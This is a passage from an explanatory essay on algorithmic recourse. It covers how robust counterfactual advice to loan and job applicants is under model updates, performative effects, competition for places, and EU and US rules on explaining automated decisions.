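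One could instead change the model so that people gain nothing by gaming it. An insurer might stop using minivan ownership, which *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) gives as an example of a feature that predicts risk without causing it. But variables that are effects of the outcome are often among the best predictors, so dropping them makes the model less accurate. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues choose the model and the advice together, because advice that many people use to game a model will eventually force the lender to retrain it.

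Sorting features into causes and effects can be difficult even in a simple loan formula. Paying off debt and getting a higher credit limit both lower an applicant's utilisation, but only the first is likely to improve her ability to repay. To recommend only the first, a lender would have to include debt and credit limit as separate variables in its causal model, even if its scoring rule only uses their ratio.

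## When the model changes before the person reapplies

Suppose the loan applicant follows the advice in her letter. She pays down her cards until her utilisation is 50%, which brings her score to 0, and applies again six months later. By then the lender has refitted its model, and utilisation has a weight of 5 instead of 4. Her score is now 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the lender turns her down again. To score 0 under the new formula, she would have needed to reduce her utilisation to 40%, which on a card limit of $5,000 would have meant repaying another $500.

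Researchers call advice robust if it still works after a change like this. Four kinds of change can undo it.

| Source of failure | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Shifted data | In a recession, heavy card users default more often, so the weight on utilisation rises |
| Retraining on the same data | A new random starting point gives a neural network slightly different weights |
| Choice among equally accurate models | The lender switches to a forest that predicts equally well overall but refuses her |
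| Imprecise execution | She gets her utilisation down to 52% instead of 50%, for a score of −0.08 |

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for dealing with these problems. Researchers usually measure validity after retraining, which is the share of suggestions that still work under the updated model. Some also study what happens when a company has to delete people's records and update its model without them.

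### How often new data undo old advice

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model, generated advice for the people it classified unfavourably, and then trained a second model of the same kind on a changed version of the data. The table shows how much of the advice from Wachter's method failed under the second model.

| Model | Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | School results, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, before and after corrections |
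|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 66.0% | 3.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76.5% | 36.8% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57.1% | 23.7% |
| Small neural network | 91.4% | 50.0% | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |

These failures can't be predicted from a model's accuracy. On the bail data, logistic regression was 94% accurate before the update and 95.4% after it, yet almost all the advice failed. No kind of model avoided these failures on all three datasets. The school figures are the least relevant to reapplication, because they come from fewer than 130 students in each country and a school wouldn't normally replace its model with one from abroad.

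Causal advice was not reliably safer. On the German data, none of it failed with logistic regression, but 96% failed with a random forest.

Rawal and colleagues also prove that cheaper advice is more likely to fail, if the update moves the decision boundary by a random amount that averages zero. The reason is that cheap advice stops just past the boundary. They then assume that the distance by which advice overshoots the boundary follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/ρ. If the boundary of a linear model moves a distance m further from the applicants, everyone whose overshoot is less than m fails, which is a share of

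1 − e^(−ρm)

When advice overshoots by 0.1 on average, a tightening of 0.05 undoes 39% of the advice and a tightening of 0.1 undoes 63%. An exact solver can give advice with no overshoot, which any tightening undoes.

### Preparing for the worst update

One could simply aim for a higher score. Jiang and colleagues report that this may not be enough for complex models, where the score can change sharply from one point to the next. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, instead ask which update would do the most damage. Their method, ROAR, looks for the row x′ that solves

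minimise over x′: max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x′), 1) + λ c(x, x′)

Here w is the model's list of weights, δ is a change to those weights, and Δ is the set of changes to guard against, such as all changes of at most 0.1 to each weight. The loss ℓ is large when the updated model is far from approving x′, and c is the cost to the person. ROAR finds the δ in Δ that gives its current suggestion the highest loss, adjusts the suggestion slightly to reduce the loss under that δ, and repeats until the suggestion barely changes.

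In the loan example, if each weight can move by 0.1, the worst formula for the applicant has weights of 0.9 on income, −4.1 on utilisation and −0.6 on loans. With her pay and loans unchanged, she needs 2.7 − 4.1 × utilisation − 1.2 ≥ 0, so she has to reduce her utilisation to about 37%. Most of the extra reduction is needed because of the changes in the other two weights. The lower weight on income takes 0.3 points off her score and the higher penalty on loans takes off 0.2, while the change in the utilisation weight takes off only about 0.04.

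Upadhyay and colleagues rescaled the features to a common spread and guarded against shifts of up to 0.1 in each model weight. Cost in the table is the sum of the absolute changes to the features.

| Data and model | Cost, Wachter | Cost, ROAR | Works after update, Wachter | Works after update, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | 1.02 | 3.13 | 54% | 94% |
| German credit, neural network | 0.55 | 1.83 | 47% | 72% |
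| Small-business loans, logistic regression | 3.57 | 3.14 | 31% | 98% |
| Small-business loans, neural network | 3.78 | 4.90 | 52% | 97% |
| Two Portuguese schools, logistic regression | 8.37 | 10.88 | 29% | 67% |
| Two Portuguese schools, neural network | 10.09 | 21.05 | 48% | 97% |

ROAR's advice was much more likely to still work after the model was updated, but on the German data, following it took about three times as much effort. For neural networks, ROAR uses a straight-line approximation of the model near the person, so the worst case it finds may not be the real model's worst case. With a neural network on the German data, its advice worked for only 78% of people even before the update.

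The results for Wachter's method also show how much such measurements depend on the set-up. With logistic regression and the German correction, Rawal and colleagues found that 4% of the method's advice failed, while Upadhyay and colleagues found that 46% did, with large differences between repeat runs. A lender would have to measure the failure rate on its own past updates. It could use the same records to decide how large a shift to guard against, a choice ROAR leaves to the user. ROAR's search may miss the best answer. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) develops other algorithms for the same worst-case problem.

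### Choosing a probability of failure

Guarding against the worst case makes everyone do more to prepare for a combination of changes that may never happen. PROBE, the method in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022), lets people choose how much risk to accept. However, it assumes that the model stays the same and only addresses people carrying out a recommendation imprecisely, as in the paper's example of someone who needs a raise of $500 and gets $499.95.

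PROBE adds random noise to the suggested row and works out the probability Δ(x′) that the model would refuse the result. The person sets a target r, and the search adds a penalty of max(0, Δ(x′) − r) to the usual terms for prediction and distance. If the model is linear with a threshold of 0, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every feature, then

Δ(x′) = 1 − Φ(f(x′) / (σ‖w‖))

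where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Advice that lands exactly on the threshold therefore fails half the time.

Suppose only the applicant's utilisation is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Her score then has a standard deviation of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. She should aim for 48% utilisation to keep her risk of failure at 35%, 44% to keep it at 10%, and 38% to keep it at 1%.

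The next table compares PROBE (r = 35%) with Wachter's method and ROAR. Each pair of figures gives the failure rate under noise and the average cost.

| Data and model | Wachter | PROBE | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 46%, 0.62 | 34%, 1.56 | 0%, 3.56 |
| Adult, neural network | 50%, 0.30 | 35%, 1.43 | 0%, 19.80 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 45%, 0.49 | 24%, 0.60 | 0%, 1.74 |
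| Give Me Some Credit, neural network | 43%, 0.26 | 25%, 0.47 | Advice worked for only 6% of people |

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe PROBE's advice as more robust than ROAR's and as requiring smaller changes. The changes were smaller, but noise almost never undid ROAR's advice when it worked to begin with. A failure rate of one in three is also high for someone who has spent months paying off debt. People can ask for a lower rate, but they then have to make larger changes.

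The noise model is also crude, because it gives every feature the same uncertainty, including those the person has no plans to change, and adds the noise only once. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, point out that people usually carry out advice in several steps, and that errors build up. If the applicant makes four separate repayments, each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation of the total is 10 points, and she has to aim for 37% instead of 44% to keep her risk at 10%. Their method, ROSE, plans a sequence of steps and allows for more error in longer plans. It also assumes that errors are more likely in directions where the data contain more people.

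### Models that fit equally well

Predictive multiplicity means that several models can be about equally accurate but disagree about individual people. A lender that replaces one such model with another can invalidate the advice it gave an applicant, even if it has learned nothing new about risk. Retraining on the same data can produce such a replacement.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the nearest row that would get approved by every model in the set. They define the set as all weights whose loss on the training data is within ε of the best possible. Because nobody can list all of these, they approximate the set with an ellipsoid around the best weights. For a linear model with best weights w, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x′ has a simple formula, and the method requires

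w·x′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

H is a matrix that measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. The safety margin is larger for weights that can change a lot without making the model much less accurate. For example, suppose the lender's data fit almost equally well with any utilisation weight between 3 and 5, and determine the other weights exactly. The worst case for the applicant is then a weight of 5, and ElliCE would give her the 40% target that would have protected her.

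The guarantee covers only the models in the ellipsoid. With a neural network, ElliCE also keeps every layer except the last fixed, so a network retrained from scratch may fall outside the guarantee. Turbal and colleagues therefore tested ElliCE on such networks. On diabetes data, 98% of its suggestions worked under every network retrained with a new random seed, compared with 86% for ROAR. The average distance was 2.15 for ElliCE and 1.86 for ROAR. When the researchers instead altered the weights deliberately while keeping the loss low, 98% of ElliCE's suggestions worked, compared with 31% of ROAR's. ElliCE's average distance rose to 3.22 in that test, while ROAR's stayed at 1.86.

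Equally accurate models tend to disagree most where data are sparse. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, use this to avoid comparing many models during the search. Their method, DensityFlow, steers suggestions towards regions with many people from the desired class. As with other plausibility rules, a strict requirement can make the target harder or impossible to reach.

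The competing models may be of different kinds. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) takes any finite list of models, such as a logistic regression, two neural networks and a decision tree, and a limit on how much the person's features can change. Its method, ORPM, starts with equal weight on every model and finds the best row for that mixture. It then multiplies each model's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets the size of the adjustment, so the models furthest from approving that row count for more in the next round.

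Jabbari also measured how much harder recourse becomes when one change has to satisfy every model. With 24 linear models of the German credit data and a distance limit of 2, an average of 92.5% of the models could be satisfied individually. For 64.4% of people, every model could be satisfied, though possibly by different changes. A single change could satisfy all 24 models for 57.2% of people, and ORPM found one for 57.1%. Raising the limit to 5 increased ORPM's success rate to 99.7%.

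Advice designed to work under every model on a list may not work under other models. The next table gives the share of people whose advice worked under all 24 models on the list, and the share whose advice worked under all 50 new ones.

| Data and distance limit | ORPM, listed | ORPM, new | ElliCE, listed | ElliCE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, 2 | 57.0% | 35.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| German credit, 5 | 100% | 99.0% | 25.5% | 27.0% |
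| COMPAS, 5 | 94.0% | 72.5% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 50 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.0% |

The test favours ElliCE because the new models came from the same kind of ellipsoid that ElliCE guards against. Even so, a fall from 100% to 0% is a serious warning for a lender that plans to check its advice against a handful of alternative models.

Multiplicity can also widen gaps between groups. On Give Me Some Credit, ORPM's success rates for people under 40 and people 40 or older differed by 36.7 percentage points at a limit of 5 and by 19.6 at a limit of 10. On COMPAS, the gap in success rates between men and women grew from 7.0 to 16.5 points when the limit rose from 1 to 2. Many of these estimates are imprecise.

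### From German Credit to South German Credit

*Recourse Bench* includes a test of whether advice still works after the model is updated. Ahmed and colleagues generated advice for a model trained on the German credit data and checked it against a model trained on the South German credit data. These are the results for neural networks.

| Method | Works under the first model | Works under both models | Share of working advice that survived |
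|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% | 76% |
| LARR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ahmed and colleagues call the middle column future validity and describe it as the share of originally successful advice that still works, but their formula divides by everyone tested. The published figures fit a total of 50 people, so PROBE's 34% means 17 of 50, and those 50 include 20 people for whom it never had working advice. The last column, calculated from the other two, is a better measure of robustness.

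The South German dataset corrects coding errors in the original, as Upadhyay and colleagues explain. Despite its name, it doesn't cover borrowers from another region or a later period. The test therefore shows what happens when a lender corrects its records, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a recession or a change in customers.

LARR's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. With no failures among 50 people, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, and that figure accounts only for chance in which people were chosen. Another dataset or another retrained network could give a different result. In the main benchmark, for example, LARR worked for nobody on COMPAS with a neural network. PROBE's low score comes from a test it wasn't designed for. Ahmed and colleagues ran it with a 35% target for failures due to noise, and that target doesn't cover failures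 caused by a new model.

### When only time has passed

Advice can fail even if the lender doesn't change its model and the applicant follows the advice exactly, because actions take time and the applicant's other circumstances change in the meantime. This happened in De Toni and colleagues' simulations of features that drift over time.

Suppose rising prices add one percentage point a month to the applicant's utilisation. She gets it down to 50% in March but can't apply until September, when it has risen to 56% and her score is −0.24. The lender should have told her to reach 44% in March, or to be at 50% on the day she applies. A safety margin might happen to cover the difference, but a margin based on possible changes to the model's weights doesn't depend on how long she will wait. Waiting can also help her, for example by lengthening her credit history.

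To plan for this, a lender needs to forecast how the features will change, and the forecast may be wrong. Data with one row per person can't supply that forecast. Even good records of past trends may not help if economic conditions change.

### A promise to honour the advice

A lender could promise to approve anyone who reaches the target by a certain date, instead of making the target harder. It would store the target with the refusal and check a new application against both the current model and the old target. The refusal notice could give the time allowed for making the changes, as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose. Rawal and colleagues argue that when a lender can't honour its advice, the applicant suffers and the lender loses credibility.

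The main argument for a promise is that the lender, which controls the update, bears the risk. Suppose 200 people reach the 50% target and the refitted model would refuse 50 of them. Under a promise, the lender makes 50 loans that it would otherwise have refused, and nobody has to repay more than the letter asked. Robust advice would have required all 200 to get down to 40%, and others might have given up.

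But those 50 loans could be bad ones. If the weight on utilisation rose because heavy card users are defaulting more often, the promise obliges the lender to ignore that evidence, and some borrowers will end up with debts they can't repay. The lender would also have to approve people who reached 50% by getting a higher card limit, unless the letter ruled that out. The problem grows if many people follow the same advice and the lender had to refit its model because of their behaviour.

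A promise also needs conditions. The applicant's target holds only if her pay and her number of loans stay the same, so the lender would have to state in the letter what happens if she loses her job. A lender bound by its letters might set tougher targets or leave them out. The promise also wouldn't bind other lenders.

The case for promising to honor the old target is strongest when the lender has only retrained on the same data or switched between equally accurate models, because it has no new evidence that the target was too easy. If the data has shifted, the lender could limit its risk by setting a short deadline and capping the size of the loan. It could also accept near misses, so that an applicant who gets to 52% instead of 50% doesn't have to start again.

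## When many people follow the same advice

A lender's advice can cause its model to change. Suppose a lender tells thousands of refused applicants to lower their utilisation to 50%, and many do so by getting a higher card limit. When the lender next refits its model, the data will include many people with low utilisation but as much debt as before. Low utilisation will then be a weaker sign that someone will repay, so the new model will give it less weight and may refuse people who followed the advice.

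*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. In its past data, good programmers tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub. The company might advise a rejected candidate to get a degree or to post code more often. Studying for a degree builds skill, so a refitted model will probably still favor candidates with degrees. GitHub activity only reflects skill, and some tools can generate it automatically. If many candidates use these tools, activity will no longer predict skill, and a refitted model may give it no weight.

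The degree is a cause variable and GitHub activity is an effect variable. Researchers call it gaming when an action changes the prediction without improving the real outcome.

### Two ways for advice to undo itself

Advice has performative validity if it still works after the company refits its model on data from people who followed it. In König and colleagues' definition, the new data are a mixture:

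new data = α × original applicants + (1 − α) × refused applicants after following the advice

The refitted model is the best possible model for this mixture. Advice is performatively valid for a group of people if, for every α, the refitted model accepts every row in that group that the original model accepted.

Two candidates can have identical rows even though one has always had that row and the other reached it by following advice. If they are equally likely to be good programmers, the company has no reason to treat the row differently when it refits the model. If the one who followed advice is less likely to be a good programmer, candidates like that lower the average likelihood for the row. Once that average falls below the threshold, the refitted model rejects everyone with that row, including people who never received advice.

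König and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, this kind of failure has only two possible sources:

- The advice tells people to change an effect variable.
- An effect variable influences who gets advice or what it tells them to do.

They illustrate the first source with patients in a closed psychiatric facility who apply to spend a day outside. The facility uses a general score C and the result E of a quick examination of the patient's mood that day. Higher values of either indicate a safer patient. The patient's true state is Y = C + noise, the examination gives E = Y + noise, and the patient is safe if Y ≥ 0. With standard normal noise, the best model approves patients with C + E ≥ 0.

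A patient with C = −1 and E = 0 could get approval by changing their answers to raise E to 1. Half of the patients who naturally score C = −1 and E = 1 are safe. But rehearsed answers carry no information about mood, so only C helps predict whether this patient is safe. If their mood on the next attempt is unrelated to their mood on the first, the chance that they are safe is 16%. Once the data include such patients, the share of patients with C = −1 and E = 1 who are safe drops below half, and the refitted model refuses anyone with those scores.

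### How advice to get a degree can fail

The second source of failure can affect even advice about causes. In another example from König and colleagues, half of all candidates have a degree. Candidates also vary in autonomy, which the company can't observe and which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Candidates without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and candidates with a degree are qualified if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among candidates without one, only those who are qualified are active.

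| Degree | GitHub activity | Share qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | Reject |
| No | Yes | 100% | Invite |
| Yes | Yes | 55% | Invite |

The company rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. Suppose they follow its advice and get degrees. They are now qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, which is true of 0.10/0.55, or 18%, of them. But they have the same row as the other graduates. If they make up a fifth of the people with that row, the share who are qualified is

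0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 55% = 47.6%

(The paper prints 48.4%, which doesn't match its own terms.) With a threshold of 50%, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

This happens because the candidates' lack of GitHub activity showed that they had low autonomy. The company used that information to decide whom to advise, but the candidates' new rows no longer contain it. The company could avoid the problem by leaving GitHub activity out of its model, though the model would then be somewhat less accurate. The problem also disappears if the unobserved influences are unrelated from one attempt to the next, or if the old and new rows reveal the same information about those influences. The second condition holds, for example, when all the equations are linear and have additive noise.

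The advice in this example was also poor to begin with, because 82% of the people who followed it remained unqualified. A company that knew the full equations could have predicted this, but one that knew only the average effect of a degree would have expected 55% to qualify.

### What happened after refitting

König and colleagues tested nearest counterfactuals, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse, which aims to change the real outcome. They used five families of invented equations and a causal model fitted to real data on first-year college grades, with ten runs for each. A third of the data for refitting came from simulated people who had followed the advice. The table shows how many percentage points these people's acceptance rate fell when the refitted model replaced the original.

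| Equations | Nearest counterfactual | Causal recourse, full equations | Causal recourse, averages | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise added | 94 | 93 | 90 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise added | 88 | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise multiplied | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear with noise, then cubed | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| College grades | 81 | 81 | 79 | 0 |

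The researchers deliberately made effect variables easier to change than cause variables. Nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse therefore changed the effect variables, while improvement-focused recourse changed only the causes. The experiment shows how badly advice about effects can fail, but not how often these methods would give such advice if the difficulty of changing each variable were realistic. The problem also barely appeared in one family of equations.

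The perfect record of improvement-focused recourse is most informative for the three families where the theory doesn't guarantee it. The theory does guarantee it for the college model, because the researchers fitted linear equations with added noise. Also, no real students acted on the advice.

### Why borderline approvals lead to more mistakes

Advice can increase a lender's error rate even before the lender refits its model. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) prove in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that this always happens when the lender has the best possible model and the advice takes people just to the decision boundary.

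Suppose 100 applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying, and the lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance. The lender refuses all 100 and makes about 10 mistakes, because about 10 would have repaid. Now suppose they all follow advice that takes them to the boundary, and the lender approves them.

- If their real chances rise to match their new rows, 50 default, so the lender makes 50 mistakes.
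- If their real chances stay at 10%, 90 default, so it makes 90.

In *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (2023), Fokkema explains that people near the decision boundary are hard to classify because slightly different details would have changed the decision. Few people are normally near it, but counterfactual advice sends many there at once. In a worked example with two overlapping bell-shaped groups, the error rate rises from about 12% to 31% if people's real chances improve, and to 50% if they don't.

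Fokkema and colleagues also simulated advice on census data, assuming that following it did improve people's chances. With Wachter's method, the error rates of five neural networks rose from about 16% to between 27% and 38%, but the error rate of a model made of boosted decision trees fell from 15% to 5%. The researchers suggest that such exceptions may occur when a model does little better than guessing on the people it refuses. That explanation seems unlikely here, since this model had the lowest error rate before anyone followed the advice.

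A higher error rate doesn't always leave the lender worse off. A 50% threshold makes sense if the lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default. If 50 borrowers repay and 50 default, the lender breaks even, as it did when it refused everyone, and 40 more people can now repay. The 50 who default may be worse off, though. If only 10 repay, the lender and most of the borrowers lose.

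A lender that expects people to follow its advice can protect itself by raising the score it requires for a loan. Suppose refused applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 0.5 points. If the lender raises its threshold from 0 to 0.5, people who already scored between 0 and 0.5 have to make changes to get a loan, and those below 0 give up. The same people get loans as before. The lender gains if the changes make people more likely to repay, but if the changes only improve their scores, the effort is wasted.

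### Fifty rounds of advice

Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 rounds of advice and retraining in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*. In each round, 5% of the people in the unfavourable class received and followed advice, and the researchers then trained the model further on the changed data. They tested it on separate data using the F-score, which falls when a model wrongly approves or rejects people.

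On artificial data with overlapping classes, the F-score fell by 5 to 10 points even with the methods that did the least damage. The final models classified up to a quarter of the people differently from the original models. On credit card data, the F-score fell by more than 10 points on average.

In the paper's illustration, the boundary moves towards the people still being refused, so later applicants need smaller changes. A bank in this position would lend to more people, but these borrowers would be riskier on average. König and colleagues' refitted models rejected people instead. The difference probably comes from how the simulations record outcomes. Altmeyer and colleagues counted everyone who followed the advice as a good case, so their models never learned from a default, whereas a real lender would eventually see who repaid.

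To limit the damage, Altmeyer and colleagues propose adding a penalty for harm to other people to the loss that a search minimises. One version measures this harm by how badly the current model fits the new row. Another uses the row's distance from the average approved person. Both reduced the changes to the model on artificial data, but the results on real data were weaker. Both also make the advice harder to follow. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that people who receive advice should share the burden, because a lender or university whose model loses too much accuracy may stop giving advice.

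### Is gaming always wrong?

People can game a model without meaning to. Fokkema and colleagues avoid the word "gaming" because someone may follow advice in good faith without becoming any more likely to repay a loan. Altmeyer and colleagues describe students who work hard for credentials that help them get into university but don't help them finish their degree. A company that advises a candidate to be more active on GitHub has little reason to object if the candidate follows that advice.

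Deliberate gaming can also be a fair response to a poor model. Suppose a skilled programmer has spent ten years working on an employer's private code and has posted almost nothing on GitHub, so a hiring model rejects her for lack of activity there. If she uses a tool to generate some activity, she gets the interview she should have had, and the company avoids a mistake. One could argue that the company should bear the consequences of relying on such a weak sign of skill. König and colleagues note that attempts to prevent gaming can also place unfair burdens on applicants.

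This argument works best for people whom the model has misjudged, but unqualified candidates can use the same tools. If enough of them do, the refitted model will no longer use GitHub activity, and self-taught programmers with real activity will lose their best evidence. The argument may therefore excuse the programmer, but it doesn't justify a company recommending automated activity to everyone. A coding test would let her show her skill without weakening other candidates' evidence.

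### More people than places

Even advice that improves people can fail if there aren't enough places. Suppose a lender can make three loans a month and gives them to the applicants with the highest scores. Last month the third-highest score was 0, so the lender told ten refused applicants to reach 0, and they all did. At most three of the ten can get a loan this month, and only one can if two new applicants score above 0.

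Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, define the reliability of recourse as

people who reached the old threshold and were accepted / people who reached the old threshold

counting only those who had been refused before. In the example, it is at most 3/10, or 1/10 with the two new applicants.

One simulation ran for 50 rounds, starting with 100 people. In each round, the top 10 were accepted and left, and between 8 and 12 new people joined. In one version, people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. When each person had at least about a 50% chance of acting and at least nine new people joined per round, reliability was close to zero. Advice that is easier to follow can be less reliable because more people follow it. In another version, people could do more or less than the advice required. When fewer people joined than left, the acceptance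 threshold fell over time, so the advice was reliable but some people did more than they needed to.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies a harder case, where the people accepted the first time have to compete again. If refused applicants only reach the old threshold, those already above it still fill the places. In Jabbari's tests, people who followed advice aimed at the old threshold made an effort, but hardly any more of them were accepted than if they had done nothing.

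Jabbari's method sets higher targets and chooses which people to advise. On California income data, with places for 40% of people, 51.4% of those initially refused were later accepted under this method when each person could make fairly large changes. They made up about 31% of everyone and took roughly three-quarters of the places, so most of the people accepted the first time lost theirs. A single higher target for everyone worked about as well and required little more than half the effort.

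Choosing whom to advise can prevent wasted effort. In one artificial dataset, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of a selected group, raised the acceptance rate only from 13.9% to 14.4% but more than doubled the effort spent by people who failed. However, selection keeps a possible route to approval from some people, and it can be unfair. On the Adult census data, the method selected 84% of eligible men for advice but only 67% of eligible women, and men's acceptance rate rose about twice as much as women's.

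When there are several lenders, coordination can help. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, imagine a central planner who matches applicants to lenders. Suppose two lenders have one place each, and reaching approval would cost two applicants the following amounts of effort:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 1 | 2 |
| Second applicant | 1 | 5 |

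Separate advice would send both applicants to lender A, where one would fail. The planner would send the first to B and the second to A, for a total effort of 3. Khotanlou and colleagues use "welfare gap" to mean how far a result falls short of everyone getting their best option, though their formula gives less weight to differences between large amounts of effort. Moving lender B's place to lender A would remove the gap. Real lenders have no such planner and may not want to give up customers to a competitor.

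A single lender could at least tell people their chances. Fonseca and colleagues suggest giving applicants a deadline and their probability of success if they make the changes by then. The lender could estimate that probability from how many people usually reapply, how much they improve and how many new applicants arrive. An applicant who knew her chance was 30% might still pay down her cards, since she would have less debt either way, but she might not pay for something that only raised her score.

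## What rejected applicants are told, and what helps them

An applicant can weigh her chances only if the lender tells her something about them. EU law gives her a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and US law gives her a right to the lender's main reasons for rejecting her. Neither requires the lender to say what she would have to change or how likely she is to succeed next time.

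### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as the refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows them in some cases, for instance when the person has explicitly agreed. She can then give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the GDPR doesn't define.

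In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice explained what applicants rejected after an automated assessment are entitled to know. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit-scoring company's automated assessment had found her uncreditworthy. The scoring company explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

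An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should give CK her data, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The Court of Justice was more concerned with whether she could understand what she received. It held that she has a genuine right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result, and that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step provides one. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used, even if the system is complicated.

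In one paragraph, the Court comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation when it suggests that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A letter saying "if your utilisation had been 50%, we would have approved you" seems to fit. But other kinds of explanation are acceptable too, and the variation doesn't have to be one she could bring about, so "if you had been ten years older" would also fit. That makes sense because the right is mainly meant to let people contest decisions, and a feature nobody can change may be the best ground for doing so.

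Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI, even when a person makes the final decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness and choosing job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't mention what would have changed the result.

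It is hard to say when this right starts. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk and what requirements they must meet, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The amendment did not change Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that dates the amendment doesn't specifically address stay the same.

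Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but a lender could argue that nobody can use it until December 2027 because no system is legally high-risk before then. Even after that date, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private lender that keeps its old system may therefore never have to give explanations under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

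### Adverse-action notices in the US

In the US, a lender that refuses someone credit has to send an adverse-action notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

Lenders usually give the reasons for a rejection as reason codes, a ranked list of the features that counted most against the applicant. The list doesn't include target values for those features. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

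The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The table shows both comparisons for the loan applicant with a score of −1.6, using invented averages.

| | Applicant | All applicants | Points behind them | Those who just passed | Points behind them |
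|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $3,000 | $4,000 | 1 | $4,200 | 1.2 |
| Utilisation | 90% | 40% | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Open loans | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The first comparison puts utilisation first on her list, then income and open loans. The second puts income first and leaves out loans. Both lists are accurate, but Cheon and colleagues found that such lists often contain no feature whose change alone would get the person approved.

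The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025 and set out that November to narrow the regulation's rules on discrimination. Neither step removed the duty to give specific reasons, because Congress wrote that duty into the Act itself.

None of these EU or US rules requires recourse. A lender can comply with all of them while rejecting an applicant who has no way to change the model's prediction, and it doesn't have to check whether she has one.

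### Planning courses for rejected interns

The law leaves lenders some choice of format, so it would help to know which format leads to better plans. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested this by asking people recruited online to play the role of career counsellors for students turned down for paid internships.

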